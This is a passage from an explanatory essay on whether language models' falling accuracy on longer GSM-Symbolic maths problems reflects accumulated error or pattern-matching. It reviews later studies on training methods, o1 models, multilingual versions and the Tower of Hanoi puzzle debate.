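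The third task in Chapra and colleagues' benchmark fits this explanation. Alliances and rivalries among ten people build up step by step, and each new one can change what the others imply. Claude's fitted rate predicts 48% accuracy at 5 steps and 23% at 10, but Claude scored 35% and 5%.

GSM-P1 and GSM-P2 are among the tasks that grow, since each added clause brings new text and usually new quantities. A falling success rate per step is therefore a reasonable explanation for much of the accelerating drop in accuracy, alongside harder steps and arithmetic slips. It would mean that models are worse at using familiar steps in longer problems, as Mirzadeh and colleagues believe, but it would not show whether models match patterns or reason and lose track of the problem.

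Joining unrelated problems makes a task longer without adding connections between its parts. Zhang and colleagues made 250 pairs of maths problems from different subjects and tested whether accuracy on each pair equalled the product of the two separate accuracies, as accumulated error predicts. Most of the 11 reasoning models they tested, which write out long working before answering, did not follow this rule. Their measure records how far each result was from the prediction but not in which direction, so it can't show whether the pairs were harder than predicted. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 did better on the longer problem. It solved a squaring problem 38% of the time, but 50% of the time when it first had to work out a sum.

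### The comparison with people

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people. They comment on students and scratch paper, but do not say how students' accuracy would change between a four-step problem and a ten-step one.

Small slips add up for people as well. A pupil who gets 99% of steps right would solve 90% of ten-step problems, and one who gets 97% right would solve 74%. Some decline among pupils would therefore be expected and would settle little. It would be more useful to give pupils all four versions and measure what share of their accuracy they keep with each added clause. If that share also shrank, the models' accelerating decline could not count as a sign of pattern-matching. If it stayed level for pupils who started at the same accuracy as the models, that would be much stronger evidence that models handle longer problems differently from pupils.

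## Whether training or newer models remove the decline

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested two kinds of practice, and neither improved accuracy on GSM-P2. Practice should have helped if models do worse on longer problems only because they lack it. If they copy solution steps from training, practice should help with problems like those they practised on but do little for the next length up.

### The two tests in the paper

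In the first test, Mirzadeh and colleagues took some of the prompt's eight worked examples from GSM-P1 instead of taking them all from GSM8K. Accuracy on GSM-P2 did not improve, so the low scores are probably not due to the usual examples being short.

The way the examples are written may matter more than their length. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the eight solutions in four formats, two in ordinary language and two as Python functions, and tested them on the eight models whose accuracy had dropped significantly between the original problems and the base version. For five of these models, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four formats, though it may not have been zero. The team did not test the longer versions.

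In the second test, Mirzadeh and his co-authors fine-tuned Phi-3.5 by continuing its training on 10,000 problems from the 50 GSM-P1 templates they had set aside. Its accuracy rose slightly on GSM-P1 and fell on GSM-P2. They say that the question needs more research, but that the results so far suggest "scaling training data will not be helpful" for improving reasoning.

One small model can't support a conclusion that broad. A claim about scaling needs results from several amounts of training data, and GSM-Symbolic reports only one. The 10,000 problems also had limited variety, since each template supplied about 200 versions of the same story. The training barely improved accuracy on GSM-P1, the length it was meant to teach, so its failure on longer problems is weak evidence about whether better training would carry over.

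### Training by reward

Later researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions instead of imitating set ones. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of solution that earned a reward more likely.

Whether training helps or harms can depend on the method. In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) taught models to replace the numbers in a problem with symbols and solve it in general form. Samy Bengio co-wrote both this paper and GSM-Symbolic. On the base version of GSM-Symbolic, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 34.0% with ordinary prompting, 29.6% after fine-tuning alone, and 44.6% when reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning. A stronger model with 7 billion parameters scored 87.7%, 78.5% and 90.2% under the same three conditions. Reinforcement learning did not always help. When Gao and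 colleagues applied it to ordinary GSM8K solutions, the small model scored 32.3%, lower than with ordinary prompting.

The clearest results for the longer versions come from Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*. They converted 1,500 GSM8K problems into short algebra programs and had GPT-5-mini make the programs harder, using instructions tuned to produce problems that the model in training got wrong. A solver worked out the new answers, and GPT-5-mini turned the programs back into stories. The table shows accuracy for two Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on these problems and the originals.

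| Model | Base version | GSM-P1 | GSM-P2 | Share of base accuracy kept on GSM-P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before | 64.2% | 50.0% | 23.5% | 37% |
| 1.5B, after | 77.5% | 65.6% | 35.4% | 46% |
| 3B, before | 80.8% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 56% |
| 3B, after | 84.3% | 76.9% | 56.0% | 66% |

Both models improved on GSM-P2 by 11 or 12 points, so training can help with longer problems, but it did not remove the decline. The gap between the base version and GSM-P2 narrowed from 35.8 points to 28.3 for the 3B model and widened slightly, from 40.7 to 42.1, for the 1.5B model.

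It is also unclear whether the training helped with length specifically or just made every step more reliable. Under the accumulated-error formula, the 3B model's gain on the base version alone would raise its GSM-P2 score to about 53%, slightly less than the 56.0% it reached. The same calculation gives 44% for the 1.5B model, which reached only 35.4%.

The carefully tuned instructions account for only part of the gain. When Yeo and colleagues just told GPT-5-mini to modify each program, the 3B model still reached 53.8%. Their results table lists a 10.96-point advantage for the full method over training on the original GSM8K problems, but the comparison row repeats the model's scores from before training. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the model reached 49.6% after training on the original problems alone.

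### Practice on chained problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, trained the same 3B model on longer problems made by joining GSM8K questions. (This is a different Ivanova from the critic of GSM-Symbolic.) In one chain, a babysitter's earnings set the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed for the wallet sets the number of pages in a letter. The model started with single questions, worked up to chains of five, and was rewarded only for its final answer.

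Accuracy on GSM-P2 rose from 43.1% to 47.6% after training on single questions, and to 52.0% after training on chains. On GSM-P1 the figures were 67.1%, 71.4% and 73.3%. The starting scores are about two points below those Yeo and colleagues measured for the same model, so small differences between the two studies mean little.

The chains give better evidence that training can help with length. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single questions. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-question chains, but it solved 35.1%. After training, it solved 86.0% of single questions and 58.5% of two-question chains, compared with the 73.9% expected if errors were independent. The shortfall more than halved, while accuracy on single questions rose by only about three points. Some of the shortfall may not be due to length, because feeding one answer into the next question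 can produce awkward numbers and odd stories.

Accuracy still fell steeply as the chains grew. The trained model solved 9.8% of five-question chains, the longest it had been trained on, and 2.2% of eight-question chains. On chains of six to eight questions, it did much better than the original model even when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Motwani and colleagues take this to mean that the model had learned something new, and had not just become more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

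### The same data, opposite results

*From Reasoning to Code*, by Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026), shows most clearly how much depends on the training settings. They trained a 7B Qwen model to answer GSM8K problems with short programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, and rewarded it when the program gave the right answer. The table gives scores with one worked example in the prompt. A problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is correct, so these scores are higher than single-attempt ones.

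| Training | GSM8K | GSM-P1 | GSM-P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 75.4% | 58.8% |
| Standard | 67.2% | 47.0% | 20.1% |
| With a reward for reasoning length | 85.6% | 78.7% | 67.9% |
| With that reward and no penalty for change | 89.3% | 80.3% | 71.7% |

Under standard training, the model's written reasoning became shorter and its accuracy on GSM-P2 fell by almost two-thirds. Pennino and colleagues then added a reward for reasoning of a set length (about 90 to 130 tokens) and removed a penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour. Accuracy on GSM-P2 rose above its starting point, although the training problems had not been made longer.

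If Pennino and colleagues had stopped after the first run, they could have concluded that training on GSM8K makes a model much worse at longer problems. Mirzadeh and his co-authors' fine-tuning result has the same weakness, because it comes from one model and one training recipe. The Prolog scores are also harder to interpret, because the model knew little Prolog at the start, so part of its improvement is in writing the language, and because the interpreter does the arithmetic. Even in the best run, training did not remove the decline, though the drop in score from GSM8K to GSM-P2 shrank from 22.6 points to 17.6.

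### The o1 models

One model in the original study showed no decline. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, write long working before they answer. Their scores appear below with those of GPT-4o, which only does so when asked.

| Model | GSM-M1 | Base version | GSM-P1 | GSM-P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-mini | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% |
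| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

o1-preview did slightly better on the longest problems than on the shortest. o1-mini followed almost the same path as GPT-4o, so the habit of writing long working can't be the whole reason for o1-preview's result.

Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that o1-preview is robust at every length. They suggest that the o1 models' strong results may come from better data and procedures in the later stages of training. But they say both o1 models share the limitations of the open models, and point to GSM-NoOp, the version with irrelevant statements, on which o1-preview scored 77.4%.

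That explanation is hard to reconcile with the conclusion they drew from Phi-3.5. The two are compatible only if "scaling training data" means adding more data of the same kind, and in that case the fine-tuning test is not evidence that better data or other methods would fail.

The result is a bigger problem for the general claim that current language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Either o1-preview is an exception and the claim does not hold for language models in general, or a pattern-matcher can stay as accurate when clauses are added. If the second is true, a decline no longer reliably distinguishes pattern-matching from reasoning. Mirzadeh and his co-authors in effect take the second option by turning to GSM-NoOp, and their argument then depends on a test unrelated to length.

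A defender of the paper could plausibly answer that the problems in GSM-P2 are too short to lower o1-preview's accuracy. On the S-shaped curves that Zhou and colleagues found, a stronger model has a longer flat stretch before the drop, so o1-preview might well decline with five or ten more clauses. But weaker models would then differ from it in where the drop begins, which is a difference of degree.

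### Models from 2025 and 2026

Developers of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 do not appear to have published scores on GSM-P1 or GSM-P2. There are recent results on the base version, mostly for smaller open models. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) translates the 100 templates from English into 14 other languages and tests model families including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. In English, accuracy was 1.7 points lower on new versions than on the original problems, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 4.0. Across all languages the average loss was 3.1 points, and more accurate models did not lose less. These figures measure the effect of new names and numbers, not of longer problems.

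A strong model's mistakes on grade-school problems have become a useful way to find bad questions. To check their templates, Enevoldsen and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, on 20 versions of each problem and reviewed by hand every template it got wrong, looking for faults in the question. One problem asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, which has two defensible answers, 200 per cent or 25 percentage points.

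Leading models now solve far harder problems than those in GSM-Symbolic. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very difficult benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. It would be surprising if such a model became less accurate as the phone-call problem grew from four steps in its basic version to ten in its longest.

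### Longer puzzles

Mirzadeh continued the argument in a March 2025 interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, where he distinguished intelligence from achievement. Under that distinction, o1-preview's steady scores would be an achievement, but what produced them would remain an open question.

In June, Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made arbitrarily long. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, even though their output limit allowed more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

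Accumulated error would produce some of this collapse. A ten-disk tower needs at least 1,023 moves, so a solver that got 99.9% of moves right would finish only 36% of the time. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and their colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Accumulated error explains this less convincingly, and they suggest that the model had seen few river crossings of that size in training.

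Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that listing every move for a large tower can exceed the answer length limit, and that several models could write a short program to solve a 15-disk tower. The most damaging objection was that the models had scored zero on the larger river crossings, with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which have no solution.

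Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran both puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When given only solvable river crossings, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at around eight disks, which require at least 255 moves, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time. The limit on answer length was therefore not the only cause of the failures.
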